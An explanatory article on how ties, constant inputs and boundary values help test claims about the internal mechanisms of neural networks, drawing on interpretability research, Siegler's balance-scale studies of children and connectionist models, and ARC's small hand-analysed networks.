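# Ties, constant inputs and boundary values as tests of how a neural network computes

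## Why unusual inputs can show how a network computes

A neural network is a computer program built from many small arithmetic units. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the outputs are right. Nobody writes down the steps the finished network uses to get from a question to an answer, so researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability try to work them out afterwards. The steps can be odd. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, mentions a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. The network used Fourier transforms, which turn numbers into combinations of waves, whereas a person might carry digits. Researchers understood the network's method only in retrospect.

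A network's mechanism is the set of internal steps by which it turns an input into an output, and a mechanistic claim is a claim about which steps those are. "This network subtracts one number from the other and checks the sign" is a mechanistic claim, whereas "this network picks the larger of two numbers" describes only behaviour. A thousand right answers do little to support the mechanistic claim, because plenty of other procedures would have given the same answers. A network might even use one procedure on most inputs and a different one on a few.

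Researchers therefore sometimes use inputs that ordinary testing seldom includes. A tie is an input in which two quantities that the task compares are equal. A constant input has the same value in every position, such as one word repeated fifty times. A boundary value lies at or next to the edge of a range, such as the longest text a model accepts.

### Rules that part company on ties

Suppose the task is to answer "left" or "right" according to which of two numbers, a and b, is larger. Two possible rules are "left if a ≥ b" and "left if a > b". For digits from 0 to 9, the rules agree on 90 of the 100 possible pairs and differ on the 10 ties. If a and b are continuous random numbers, the probability of an exact tie is zero (or tiny on a real computer, which stores numbers with limited precision), so random testing would in practice never distinguish the two rules.

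The tie is here a diagnostic input: an input chosen because rival explanations predict different outputs for it. Whether an input is diagnostic depends on which rivals are in play, which is easy to forget. Add a third rule, "left if a > b − 0.5":

| a, b | a ≥ b | a > b | a > b − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 3 | left | left | left |
| 3, 7 | right | right | right |
| 7, 7 | left | right | left |
| 7, 7.3 | right | right | left |

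The third rule gives the same answer as the first for all whole numbers, including ties. The two rules differ only on numbers that are close but unequal, such as 7 and 7.3, and a tester would have little reason to try that pair without already having the third rule in mind. Psychologists used the same logic when they chose balance-scale problems to find out which rule a child was using.

Each of the three rules is also a single procedure, so a surprising answer on a tie can rule one out without being evidence that the network switched to a different procedure.

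### How one network can hold several regimes

A regime is a set of inputs on which the network uses the same mechanism. A mechanism switch is the change in mechanism when the input moves from one regime to another. Ordinary parts of a network make such switches possible.

The most common kind of unit is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit. It adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and outputs the total if it is positive (the unit is on) or zero if it isn't (the unit is off). *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) uses "activation pattern" for the full list of which units are on, and "linear region" for all the inputs that share one pattern. Within a region, each unit either always passes on its total or always outputs zero, so the whole network computes one linear formula. The formula can change from one region to the next. In *Locally Linear Attributes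 of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020), a tiny network for a version of the exclusive-or problem divides the plane of possible inputs into only three linear regions.

A network can compute the larger of two numbers, a and b, with a single ReLU, as b + max(0, a − b). The unit is off and the output is b when a is smaller than b, and the unit is on and the output is a when a is larger. The two cases meet at ties, where a = b. Both formulas give the same number there, so the output at a tie doesn't show which formula produced it.

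Where two regimes join smoothly, the inputs that distinguish them lie a little way from the boundary, so a boundary value is not always a diagnostic input. Hamburg and Roman (2025) give an example in *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus*, a guide for software testers. A bank charges 1% of a trade, with a minimum of €1, so the rule changes at €100. But the fee rounds to €1.00 at €99.99, €100.00, €100.01 and €100.02, whichever rule the program applies. The closest amounts at which the two rules give different fees are €99.49 and €100.50, so those are the amounts worth trying.

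Not every linear piece is a regime. *Locally Linear Attributes* cites experiments in which the number of pieces grew as a power of the number of ReLUs, with the number of input dimensions as the exponent, and image networks often have a thousand or more input dimensions. Neighbouring pieces may differ only in whether one unit among thousands is on. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) points out that adjacent regions with different on/off patterns sometimes compute the same linear function. A claim that the mechanism has switched between two pieces therefore needs some account of what the units on each side are doing.

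Attention is the other part that matters here. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, an attention head gives every position in the text a score and then takes a weighted average of the information at those positions. The softmax function turns scores into weights:

weight of position i = exp(score i) / sum of exp(score k) over all positions k

With two positions scoring 4 and 0, the weights are about 98% and 2%, and the head has in effect picked one. With scores of 4 and 4 they are 50% and 50%. Feed in a constant input of n words and, if the scores depend only on the words, every position gets 1/n. A head that usually selects now averages, and nothing inside it has switched. It is the same formula throughout. (In most language models position affects the scores too, so the shares are seldom exactly equal.)

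Theorists often replace softmax with an idealised "hard" attention that looks only at the top-scoring position, so they need a rule for ties. Some divide the weight equally among the tied positions, while others take the leftmost or the rightmost. The choice can change what a transformer is able to compute. In *Unique Hard Attention*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) proved that the leftmost rule gives a strictly weaker machine than the rightmost for transformers with limited numerical precision and no information about position, in which each position sees only earlier ones. With the rightmost rule, such a transformer can fetch the word immediately before the current one by giving all earlier positions the same score. With the leftmost rule, the same tie fetches the first word of the text. Under the same conditions, ordinary softmax attention has only the power of the leftmost version,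 and Jerad and colleagues suggest this is why transformers have trouble finding the most recent of several instructions.

### Circuits, ablation and patching

Researchers can't tell from outputs alone which mechanism a network uses, so they intervene inside it. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out one task. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) formally defines a circuit as a smaller graph within the graph of the whole network, in which neurons are points and weighted connections are lines.

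Ablation means replacing a component's output with zero, an average, or a value from another input to see what changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled than zero, since zero is not a special value for the network.

Activation patching is more selective. It copies an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another, to test what that value causes. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs a language model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing the values at one chosen layer with the saved ones. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that layer carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The researcher repeats this for the other layers. The test can't detect information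 that the two prompts share, such as that both are in English and concern the location of a building.

The direction of copying matters too, because patching values from a working run into a spoiled one shows which values are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching the other way shows which are necessary to keep it. If either of two components can do the job alone, spoiling just one changes nothing, which can wrongly suggest that neither matters. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this kind of redundancy in real models. When an experimenter disables the attention heads that usually perform a task, "backup heads" can take over, so the experiment itself changes which mechanism the model uses. They cite work in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss.

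Faithfulness is how closely a circuit on its own reproduces the output of the whole network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) turns this into a ratio. Take some measure of performance, averaged over a dataset, and call it M for the whole network, C for the circuit with everything else ablated, and E for the network with everything ablated:

faithfulness = (C − E) / (M − E)

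A perfect circuit has a faithfulness score of 1. If the margin in favour of the right answer is 4 for the whole network, 3 for the circuit alone and 0 for the fully ablated network, the score is 0.75. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) instead measures faithfulness as a distance between two sets of output probabilities, so a perfect circuit scores 0.

Two limits on this number matter for unusual inputs. First, it is an average, so a circuit that matches the network on 999 inputs out of 1,000 and does nothing useful on the last one can still score about 0.999. Second, it measures what the circuit can do by itself. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) warns that this does not show how much the intact model depends on the circuit, since other components may compensate when the circuit is removed.

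Patching results, for their part, hold for the kind of prompts that went into them, and Heimersheim and Nanda are explicit that they make no statement about behaviour elsewhere. This can bite even without exotic inputs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) looked at how GPT-2 small, an early language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects, and found that differently worded templates for the same task triggered circuits with little overlap. Since there is no end to the possible templates, the paper argues, a complete circuit for a task may be out of reach. (Whether two different circuits must mean two different mechanisms is another matter.)

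### Three readings of an odd result

When a network handles every ordinary input well but does something strange on a tie or a constant input, at least three hypotheses fit the result, so it isn't enough to show that the network has a hidden second mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have too often treated hypotheses as conclusions.

The network may have switched to a separate mechanism for the unusual input, in which different components, or the same components in different roles, produce the output.

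An unusual input can also push a single mechanism outside the range where it works. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. On sets of that size, the head put its weight cleanly on the maximum. As the researchers kept doubling the number of items, the same mechanism spread its weight more and more evenly across them. Softmax makes this unavoidable if the gap between the highest and lowest scores never exceeds a fixed value δ. At the standard softmax setting, no item among n can then receive more than exp(δ)/n of the weight, and that limit shrinks as n grows. The researchers also measured the gap in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on a piece of code about 4,000 tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments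 a model reads), and found an average of 5.69 across its heads. At that length, a head with that gap can give a single token at most about 7% of its attention, even if it focuses sharply on one token in a short text.

The last possibility is that the measurement produced the oddity. Most networks output a list of scores, and ordinary software then reports the position of the highest. When scores tie, the result depends on that software. In the forum thread *Why dose tensor.argmax return last index of maximum values?*, a user of PyTorch, a popular library for building networks, described giving the argmax function four zeros, with no network involved, and getting back the last position instead of the first. According to the release notes for PyTorch 1.7, the function now always returns the first maximum, and the earlier choice was "platform dependent and not guaranteed". So if a network gave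 "left" and "right" exactly equal scores, the update could have changed its reported answer from "right" to "left" without any change in the network.

The same release changed how gradients behave on ties. Gradients measure how much each input affects the output, and researchers often use them to judge which inputs mattered. For the maximum of 3, 2 and 3, the old version attributed the entire effect to the last 3, and the new one attributes half to each 3. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that in patching, too, changing the performance measure or how the prompt is corrupted could change which components looked important. The sample checklist for auditing a patching result in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) therefore includes repeating the test with other measures, random seeds and sets of prompts.

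These explanations make different predictions, so they can be tested. If the software's tie rule is the cause, the raw scores will look normal, and listing the outputs in a different order will change the answer. If a single mechanism is operating outside the range where it works well, the errors should grow steadily as the input becomes less familiar, and the same components should matter throughout. If a separate mechanism took over, ablation and patching should identify components that matter on the unusual inputs and hardly at all on others. A steady change in the output doesn't rule out a switch between mechanisms, though, because the linear pieces of a ReLU network join without a jump. More than one explanation can also apply to the same case. For example, an attention head operating outside its usual range might produce nearly equal scores, rounding might make them exactly equal, and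 the tie rule would then determine the answer.

### Rare cases and coverage

How likely is random testing to miss a special case altogether? If the case turns up with frequency p, one random sample misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. Ties between random digits have p = 0.1, so 44 samples bring the chance of missing them below 1%. For p = 0.001 the chance of seeing none is about 37% after 1,000 samples and still 5% after 3,000. A constant input is much rarer. Only 10 of the 10 billion possible strings of ten digits consist of one repeated digit, and a million random strings would contain none of them 99.9% of the time. (Making sure of the single worst input is a harder problem and needs a sample-size bound of its own.)

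Choosing inputs by hand is appealing because one well-chosen tie can distinguish between explanations that a million random samples can't. But it separates only explanations that someone has already thought of, and hand-picked examples can mislead. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study of BERT, an older language model, in which people interpreted an internal direction by looking at the texts that activated it most strongly. Their interpretations differed dramatically depending on which dataset the texts came from.

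The alternative is coverage, meaning how much of the space of possible inputs a test examines, by sampling, by classes, exhaustively or by proof. Exhaustive coverage takes 100 runs for pairs of digits and 10 billion for strings of ten digits, while continuous numbers require a proof. Even complete coverage of the outputs establishes only the network's behaviour. A lookup table and a subtraction could agree on every input, so a claim about mechanism requires coverage in the interventions.

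Software engineers have long combined the two approaches. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the basic text of an international body that certifies testers, teaches them to divide the inputs into partitions whose members the program should process in the same way, and to try at least one member of each. Coverage is the share of partitions tried. Where the partitions have an order, testers add the values at the edges, because programmers often put the edge in the wrong place. Edge values can still miss errors. For a program that should reject password-style entries of five characters or fewer, Hamburg and Roman list ten wrong versions of the condition. Lengths 5 and 6 expose eight of them, and the other two need lengths 4 and 7. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020) reports that early studies cast doubt on whether these methods beat random testing, while later ones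 favoured testing the edges. Testers can read the partitions off a program's specification, but a trained network has no specification, so researchers have to find out where its regimes begin and end.

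## Balance-scale problems and the rules of children and networks

In 1976 the psychologist Robert Siegler published a way to work out which rule a child was using solely from the child's right and wrong answers. He adapted a task that Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget had introduced in the 1950s. A beam has evenly spaced pegs on each side of its pivot. In most versions, the experimenter puts a pile of identical blocks on one peg on each side while props hold the beam still. The child predicts whether the beam will tip left, tip right or balance when the props are gone, and usually gets no feedback. The beam tips toward the side with the larger torque, which here is the number of blocks times their distance from the pivot.

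### Siegler's four rules

Siegler proposed that children move through four rules as they grow up:

- Rule I: compare the numbers of blocks and ignore distance.
- Rule II: compare the numbers of blocks and, only if they are equal, compare the distances.
- Rule III: consider both, but guess when one side has more blocks and the other has the greater distance.
- Rule IV: compare the torques.

He then chose types of problem on which the rules predict different scores. The table gives the expected percentage of correct answers, from *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* (Hofman, Visser and colleagues, 2015). In the three conflict types, one side has more blocks, but the blocks on the other side are farther from the fulcrum.

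| Problem type | What it looks like | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | same blocks, same distance | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Weight | different blocks, same distance | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Distance | same blocks, different distances | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict-weight | side with more blocks goes down | 100 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict-distance | side with greater distance goes down | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
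| Conflict-balance | the two sides balance | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |

The conflict-weight row is unusual because young children should get these problems right by ignoring distance, then do worse once they start to take it into account. A correct answer on these problems is weak evidence of how much a child understands.

Wrong answers also help show whether a child is using a rule or guessing. A child using Rule I should get every conflict-balance problem wrong, but a child who guesses will also get all four wrong about 20% of the time. However, the Rule I child always picks the side with more blocks, which a guesser would do on all four problems only about 1% of the time.

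*A Network Interpretation Approach to the Balance Scale Task* (Zimmerman, 1999) reviews Siegler's results. A typical test had 24 problems, four of each type, and a child counted as using a rule if at least 20 answers fitted it. Siegler could assign 89% of 120 participants aged 5 to 17 to one of the rules in 1976, and 96% of participants aged 5 to 20 in a 1981 study. Most five- and six-year-olds used Rule I. Rule III was the most common among teenagers, and only 7% of the 1976 group used Rule IV.

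### What a tie in the number of blocks shows

Under Rule II, the child compares the numbers of blocks and goes on to compare distances only when the numbers tie. This mechanism switch is visible only on distance problems, where the numbers of blocks tie but the distances differ, because Rules I and II give the same answer to every other problem. Most studies of networks use up to five blocks and five pegs on each side, which makes 625 possible problems, and 100 of those are distance problems. Another 25 are balance problems, where the distances tie as well, so a child using either rule predicts that the beam will balance.

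But a child could give exactly the same answers without any switch. Hofman and colleagues describe a weighted-sum model, in which the child always combines both kinds of information:

θ = αΔw + (1 − α)Δd

Here Δw is the difference in blocks between the two sides (right minus left), Δd is the difference in distance, and α is how much the child relies on blocks. The child answers "right" if θ is above a threshold C, "left" if it is below −C, and "balance" otherwise.

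Suppose α is 0.9. One extra block then counts for 0.9, while the largest possible difference in distance, four pegs, counts for only 0.4, so the formula always picks the side with more blocks. When the blocks tie, only the distance term remains, and with C = 0.05 it is enough to decide the answer, so the formula agrees with Rule II on all 625 problems. If C rises to 0.45, the formula agrees with Rule I on all of them. With C = 0.25, the child gets distance problems right when the distances differ by three or four pegs and wrong when they differ by one or two.

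So a distance problem can show that distance affects a child's answers, but not that the child changes procedure when the blocks tie. The pattern at C = 0.25 is more useful because someone strictly following Rule I or Rule II would never produce it, which leaves the question of whether children do.

Some children, although not many, respond to the size of the difference in distance. Brenda Jansen and Han van der Maas gave 314 children a series of nine distance problems in which this difference first grew and then shrank. Schapiro and McClelland (2009) re-examined the results in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*. About 32% of the children followed Rule I throughout, and another 32% followed Rule II. Eleven children were right only when the difference was large enough, which is consistent with a threshold. Another 26 began to answer correctly as the difference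 grew and continued to do so as it shrank, while seven continued for only part of the decrease.

Jansen and van der Maas took the last two patterns as signs of a sudden change of rule. Schapiro and McClelland produced both patterns in a neural network whose sensitivity to distance changed only by degree, but they had to add random noise and let the network's answers adjust how much attention it gave to each kind of information. The network still didn't reproduce a few of the largest jumps. Among children who started with a typical Rule I score and did better on a second test, 57% landed between the scores that Rules I and II predict, which is hard to explain by a sudden change of rule.

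Response times are also evidence against a strict switch. Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser (2007), in *Rule transition on the balance scale task*, report that children whose answers fitted Rule II took unexpectedly long on conflict problems. In these problems the two sides hold different numbers of blocks, so a child following the rule would compare the numbers and stop. The extra time suggests that these children were also looking at distance, even though it didn't change their answers.

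### Adding instead of multiplying

Siegler's list left out a rule that many people turned out to use, which is to add the number of blocks to the distance on each side and compare the sums. Whether a problem can detect this depends on the exact numbers:

| Left side | Right side | Blocks only | Adding | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks at distance 3 | 3 blocks at distance 2 | right | balance (5 and 5) | balance (6 and 6) |
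| 4 blocks at distance 1 | 2 blocks at distance 2 | left | left (5 and 4) | balance (4 and 4) |
| 1 block at distance 4 | 2 blocks at distance 2 | right | left (5 and 4) | balance (4 and 4) |

All three are conflict-balance problems, so Siegler's scheme treats them as interchangeable. On the first, adding and multiplying give the same answer. On the second, they give different answers, but adding gives the same answer as looking only at blocks. Only the third gives a different answer for each rule.

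Few balance-scale problems can separate adding from multiplying. Zimmerman checked all 625 problems and found that adding gives the right answer to 573. Of the other 52, 40 tie by sum but not by torque, four tie by torque but not by sum, and in eight the side with the larger sum has the smaller torque. So only four of the 24 conflict-balance problems separate the two rules. Each of these has two blocks at distance 2 on one side and either four blocks at distance 1 or one block at distance 4 on the other. Zimmerman found that one published test used five conflict-balance problems, none of which could separate the rules, although some of its other conflict problems could.

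Because of this omission, Siegler's scoring counted many students with a consistent method as guessers. In *The Balance-Scale Dilemma*, Normandeau, Larivée and colleagues (1989) scored high-school students by Siegler's original rules and again by a longer list. Under the original rules, according to Zimmerman, 60.6% of the students used Rule III, meaning they guessed on conflict problems. Under the longer list, only 28.3% did, and 26% were adding.

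Hand-picked inputs usually have this weakness, and here it meant that anyone using an unlisted rule was given the nearest label or none. Adding rules to the list helps only if their answers differ. Jansen and colleagues describe a "buggy rule" for conflict problems, in which the child imagines moving the larger pile outwards one peg at a time, removing a block at each step, until either the blocks or the distances are equal. For example, three blocks at distance 2 become two blocks at distance 3. Each step adds one to the distance and takes one from the blocks, so the sum stays the same and the buggy rule always gives the same answer as adding. Even a child's answers to all 625 problems wouldn't show which of the two rules the child was using.

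Children do better on balance-scale problems when the two torques are further apart, although a child who follows a rule should treat all problems of one type alike. This is called the torque-difference effect. Zimmerman describes a 1986 experiment in which Ralph Ferretti and Earl Butterfield gave children problems with four levels of torque difference. At the highest level, 61% of children in grades 5 and 6 met the standard for Rule IV, a far larger share than among college students in other studies. Jansen and van der Maas argued that the effect appeared only with extreme differences, but Hofman and colleagues later found it with moderate ones too.

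That makes some of the evidence for the order of the rules harder to interpret. In a test adapted from Siegler's, three of the four weight problems had a torque difference of 8 and the fourth had a difference of 4, while the conflict problems had small differences. Children may have found the simple problems easier partly because the torque differences were larger. Zimmerman avoided selecting problems by giving undergraduates all 625, and found that torque difference predicted both their accuracy and speed.

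### Networks that behave as if they had rules

James McClelland built a network in 1989 to find out whether one could go through the same stages with no rules inside it. *Nature, Nurture, and Connections* (McClelland and Jenkins, 1991) explains how it worked. The network had 20 inputs, one for each possible number of blocks and each possible distance on each side. These fed four hidden units (units between the inputs and the outputs), two for blocks and two for distance. Two output units stood for "left side down" and "right side down", and the researchers counted the answer as "balance" if the outputs were within about a third of each other.

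McClelland assumed that children see weight vary more often than distance, so he made problems with equal distances five or ten times as common in training. After each round of training, he gave the network a 24-problem test based on Siegler's. After an initial period, its answers met the standard for one of the four rules 85% of the time. It usually moved through the rules in order, though it never settled firmly on Rule IV.

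The connections for blocks became strong first, which produced Rule I. The connections for distance grew more slowly and were at first too weak to push the outputs out of the "balance" range. Then they became strong enough to decide the answer when the blocks tied, which looked like Rule II. With more training, distance began to decide some of the conflict problems, and the answers looked like Rule III. A tie removed the stronger of the two signals, much as it does in the weighted-sum formula, and no step in the network checked for one.

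McClelland's design depended on the biased training and on keeping blocks and distance separate in the hidden layer. Thomas Shultz and colleagues dropped the separation by using cascade-correlation, in which a network starts without hidden units and adds them when learning stalls. Zimmerman reports that 11 of their first 16 networks went through all four stages in order.

However, a child or network could reach stage four without comparing torques, since it required getting at least 20 of the 24 problems right. If a tester draws four problems of each type at random from the 625, someone who only adds weight and distance on each side will get about 21 right on average.

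Zimmerman instead looked inside a network with four hidden units, trained on all 625 problems until it got every one right. Zimmerman compared the total input to each hidden unit with the difference between the two sums and the difference between the two torques. With one outlying problem left out, the correlation was about 0.97 for the difference in sums and 0.92 for the difference in torques (ignoring the sign). Zimmerman concluded that the network was approximating addition, partly because a single unit can only add up its inputs.

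However, the network had probably learned to compare torques, since plain adding fails on 52 of the problems that it solved. A unit that only adds can compare products if it adds logarithms, because log(blocks × distance) = log(blocks) + log(distance). Zimmerman's network had five inputs for each quantity on each side, so training could give each number whatever value worked best, including its logarithm. Across the 625 problems, a difference between sums of logarithms has a correlation of 0.97 with the difference between plain sums and 0.92 with the difference between torques. Zimmerman measured these same correlations, whereas plain adding would have given 1 and 0.95.

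Zimmerman then trained networks of the same design without the 52 problems that adding can't solve. These networks needed about 104 passes through the training problems on average, compared with about 4,092 for the full set. In a smaller network trained on the reduced set, the hidden units' activity fell into bands according to the difference between the sums, which suggests that this network probably did add. Leaving out 8% of the problems seems to have changed which mechanism the networks learned.

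### The dispute over latent classes

By then some psychologists had moved from Siegler's scoring to latent class analysis, a statistical method that doesn't need a list of rules in advance. It assumes that the population consists of a limited number of hidden groups, each with its own probability of giving each answer to each problem. The probability of a particular set of answers r is then

P(r) = Σ P(c) × P(r₁ | c) × P(r₂ | c) × …

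where the sum runs over the groups c, P(c) is the share of people in a group, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the answers to the separate problems. Suppose half the children get 90% of distance problems right and the other half get 10% right. About 33% of all the children will get four out of four. If every child instead had a 50% chance on each problem, only 6% would. The average score is the same in both cases, but the pattern of answers shows whether there are two groups.

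*Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis* (Jansen and van der Maas, 1997) applied latent class analysis to answers from 484 pupils in grades 7 and 8 and from McClelland's network. A set of distinct rules, some not on Siegler's list, could describe the pupils' answers. The same kind of model did not fit the network's answers, and Jansen and van der Maas took this to mean that the network's behaviour was not rule-like. Schapiro and McClelland object that the method assumes separate groups from the start and that its results can depend on the constraints a researcher chooses.

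In *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development*, Quinlan, van der Maas and colleagues (2007) applied latent class analysis to cascade-correlation networks. They concluded that the networks could not master torque and had learned some rules never seen in people. In a reply, *Rule following and rule use in the balance-scale task*, Shultz and Takane (2007) argued that latent class analysis tends to produce small, unreliable groups that are hard to interpret. They showed this with simulated data and recommended ignoring such groups.

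A simulation cited by Hofman and colleagues gives Shultz and Takane's reply some support. The method estimated the answers of groups of about 20 people imprecisely, but it still found the correct number of groups and put people in the right ones. Inferring a rule from a small group's estimated answers is therefore risky, but the simulation doesn't show that the group isn't real. The reply also left the problem of torque open, suggesting only that a simple extension of their network would solve it.

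In *Modeling Acquisition of a Torque Rule on the Balance-scale Task*, Dandurand and Shultz (2009) described an extension that was not especially simple. They first trained an "intuitive" network on examples until it reached stage three. To imitate what pupils learn in science lessons, they gave a second network a ready-made torque formula that it could recruit, and trained it on 25 of the 52 problems that adding can't solve. A third network estimated how likely the intuitive one was to be right. If that estimate was below 0.95, the system used the torque network's answer.

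The intuitive network did badly on the 27 held-back test problems, while the combined system got over 90% of them right. This result answers the claim that no network could go through all the stages and finish with a real torque rule. It doesn't show that a network would discover the rule under the same conditions, because the researchers had put the formula in. They had also built in a mechanism switch, which makes the system a useful comparison for Rule II. The system switches when its confidence is low, which depends partly on how close the two torques are, rather than only at an exact tie. The intuitive network solved about 47% of the conflict problems that adding can solve and only 9% of those it can't.

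### Why two groups of children gave different results

Hofman and colleagues compared the rival accounts on two groups of children, 779 who had taken a paper-and-pencil test and 808 who had played a balance-scale game in Math Garden, an online learning program. The main analysis used 566 of the Math Garden players.

The rule-based model was a latent class model in which all problems of the same type have the same probabilities within a group. A hybrid model let those probabilities change with the torque difference, x. Within each group and problem type, it sets

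log(probability of an answer / probability of "left") = β₀ + β₁x

and the rule-based model is the special case in which β₁ is zero. (For conflict-balance problems, where the torque difference is always zero, they used the difference in blocks.) To choose between models, the researchers used a score called the BIC, which rewards a good fit, penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models.

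The rule-based model fit the paper test better, with a BIC of 12,152 against 12,315. It found nine groups, six of which matched clear rules, including Rules I, II and IV and the addition rule. One of the six matched a rule that is not on Siegler's list, which predicts that the side with the smaller distance will go down. The hybrid model fit the Math Garden data better, with a BIC of 9,461 against 9,510, and found four groups. None of them matched a rule from earlier studies, and children did better when the difference between the torques was larger.

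The researchers also fitted the weighted-sum model to each child separately, and the results supported the same conclusion. On the paper test, 36% of the children had a fitted α of 1, meaning that they seemed to consider only the blocks. In Math Garden only 4% did, and most children gave blocks and distance about equal weight. But the researchers fitted this model only to conflict problems, where a child with an α close enough to 1 would always choose the side with more blocks. The children with a fitted α of 1 may therefore have given distance a small weight that would have affected their answers only when the two sides had equal numbers of blocks.

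Hofman and colleagues suspect the testing conditions explain the difference. Math Garden gave children 20 seconds per problem, told them immediately whether they were right, and rewarded fast correct answers. In other tasks, conditions like these affect whether people follow explicit rules or combine information more loosely. The Math Garden children were also younger on average, and most had practised the game before, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these factors mattered.

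## Networks that find the largest or second-largest number

Psychologists could only infer a child's rule from answers and response times, but a network with ten weights is small enough to work through by hand. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to predict the behaviour of AI systems, published a collection of small networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC's *AlgZoo* argues that the field has put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones.

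The networks ARC has studied longest receive a list of numbers and give the position of the second-largest. For the list 4, 9, 6, the right answer is the third position. They are recurrent networks, which read the list one number at a time and update a set of hidden units after each. ARC draws the numbers at random from a bell curve centred on zero, so exact ties practically never occur. A list with a tie for largest wouldn't have a single right answer.

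### A two-number network built by hand

With only two numbers, x0 and x1, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC gives a set of weights, chosen by hand, that gets every unequal pair right. There are two hidden units, here called u and v, which both start at zero. When the network reads a number x, it updates them together:

new u = ReLU(x − u + v)

new v = ReLU(−x + u − v)

After the first number, u is ReLU(x0) and v is ReLU(−x0). One of the two is always zero, and u − v equals x0 whether x0 is positive or negative. Putting that into the second update gives

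u = ReLU(x1 − x0)

v = ReLU(x0 − x1)

The network then gives position 0 the score u − v, which equals x1 − x0, and position 1 the score v − u, which equals x0 − x1. Its output is the position with the higher score.

| x0, x1 | u | v | Score for position 0 | Score for position 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7 | 4 | 0 | 4 | −4 | position 0 |
| 7, 3 | 0 | 4 | −4 | 4 | position 1 |
| 7, 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | depends on the software |

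At a tie, every value is zero, so the software's tie rule determines the answer. Current versions of PyTorch would report position 0 every time.

The active unit also changes at the tie, x0 = x1. Only u is on when x1 is larger, and only v is on when x0 is larger. The algorithm doesn't change, because the scores follow the same formula on both sides. The network needs two units only because a ReLU can't output a negative number, so one unit carries positive differences and the other carries negative ones. Counting the first step as well, the network has four on/off patterns, but the same formula holds in all of them.

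Ablation could mislead here too. If a researcher sets u to zero just before the scores are calculated, both scores become zero whenever x1 is larger. The software then reports position 0, which is correct, so accuracy stays at 100%. Setting v to zero instead cuts accuracy to 50%. The researcher might conclude that only v matters, although the two units are mirror images and software that reports the last of several tied positions would reverse the result. Replacing a unit with its average value avoids the problem, since accuracy then falls to about 84.5% whichever unit is replaced.

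Constant inputs are especially weak tests of these networks because the units have no biases, the fixed amounts that many networks add to a unit's total. Without biases, multiplying every number in the list by the same positive factor multiplies every hidden value and every score by that factor, so the order of the scores stays the same. A list of ten 1s therefore gets the same answer as a list of ten 50s. Testing a thousand constant lists would reveal no more than testing ten 1s and ten −1s (a list of zeros makes every score zero).

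### The trained version and its errors

ARC also trained a network of the same shape, which gets about 1 pair in 13,000 wrong. Its weights have the same signs as the hand-built ones, but after harmless rescaling, each unit's weight to itself is between −1 and 0 instead of exactly −1, and its weight to the other unit is 1 or more. This moves the switches away from the tie.

Suppose, for example, that these weights were −0.5 and 1.5, and that x0 is 10. Then u is ReLU(x1 − 5) and v is ReLU(15 − x1), so both units are on whenever x1 is between 5 and 15:

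| x1 | Units on | u − v |
|---|---|---|
| below 5 | v | x1 − 15 |
| 5 to 15 | both | 2x1 − 20 |
| above 15 | u | x1 − 5 |

This network still answers every unequal pair correctly, because u − v changes sign only at 10. Its formula changes at 5 and at 15, however, and nothing changes at the tie. Someone who tested only ties and near-ties would never find out that there were three formulas. (It would be a stretch to call them three mechanisms, since the network is comparing the same two numbers throughout.)

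The trained network's formulas divide the plane of possible inputs into six wedge-shaped pieces. In the four pieces where only one unit is on, ARC's ranges for the weights guarantee the right answer. The other two contain the tie line, and in each of them the score for position 1 minus the score for position 0 has the form

a₀x0 − a₁x1

The answers there are all correct only if a₀ and a₁ are equal. ARC found that they agree to within about 1 part in 2,048.

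This is enough to calculate the error rate. The network changes its answer along the line a₀x0 = a₁x1 instead of x0 = x1, and every error lies in the thin gap between the two lines. Their slopes differ by about 1/2,048, so near 45 degrees the angle between them is about half that, or 1/4,096 of a radian. One such gap lies among the positive pairs and another among the negative pairs, and together they cover about 1/2,048 of a radian out of the 2π in a full circle. Random pairs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate ARC measured.

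A tie is informative here, though not about a change of mechanism. On the input (1, 1), the two scores differ by a₀ − a₁, the mismatch that causes the errors. The sign of this difference determines the answer to every positive tie, so the software's tie rule matters only if rounding makes the scores exactly equal. Someone who knew the formula could work out the error rate almost exactly by running the network on (1, 1), (−1, −1) and one more input near each. Without the formula, the answers to ties would show only that the network is biased towards one position.

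### Estimating accuracy from the weights

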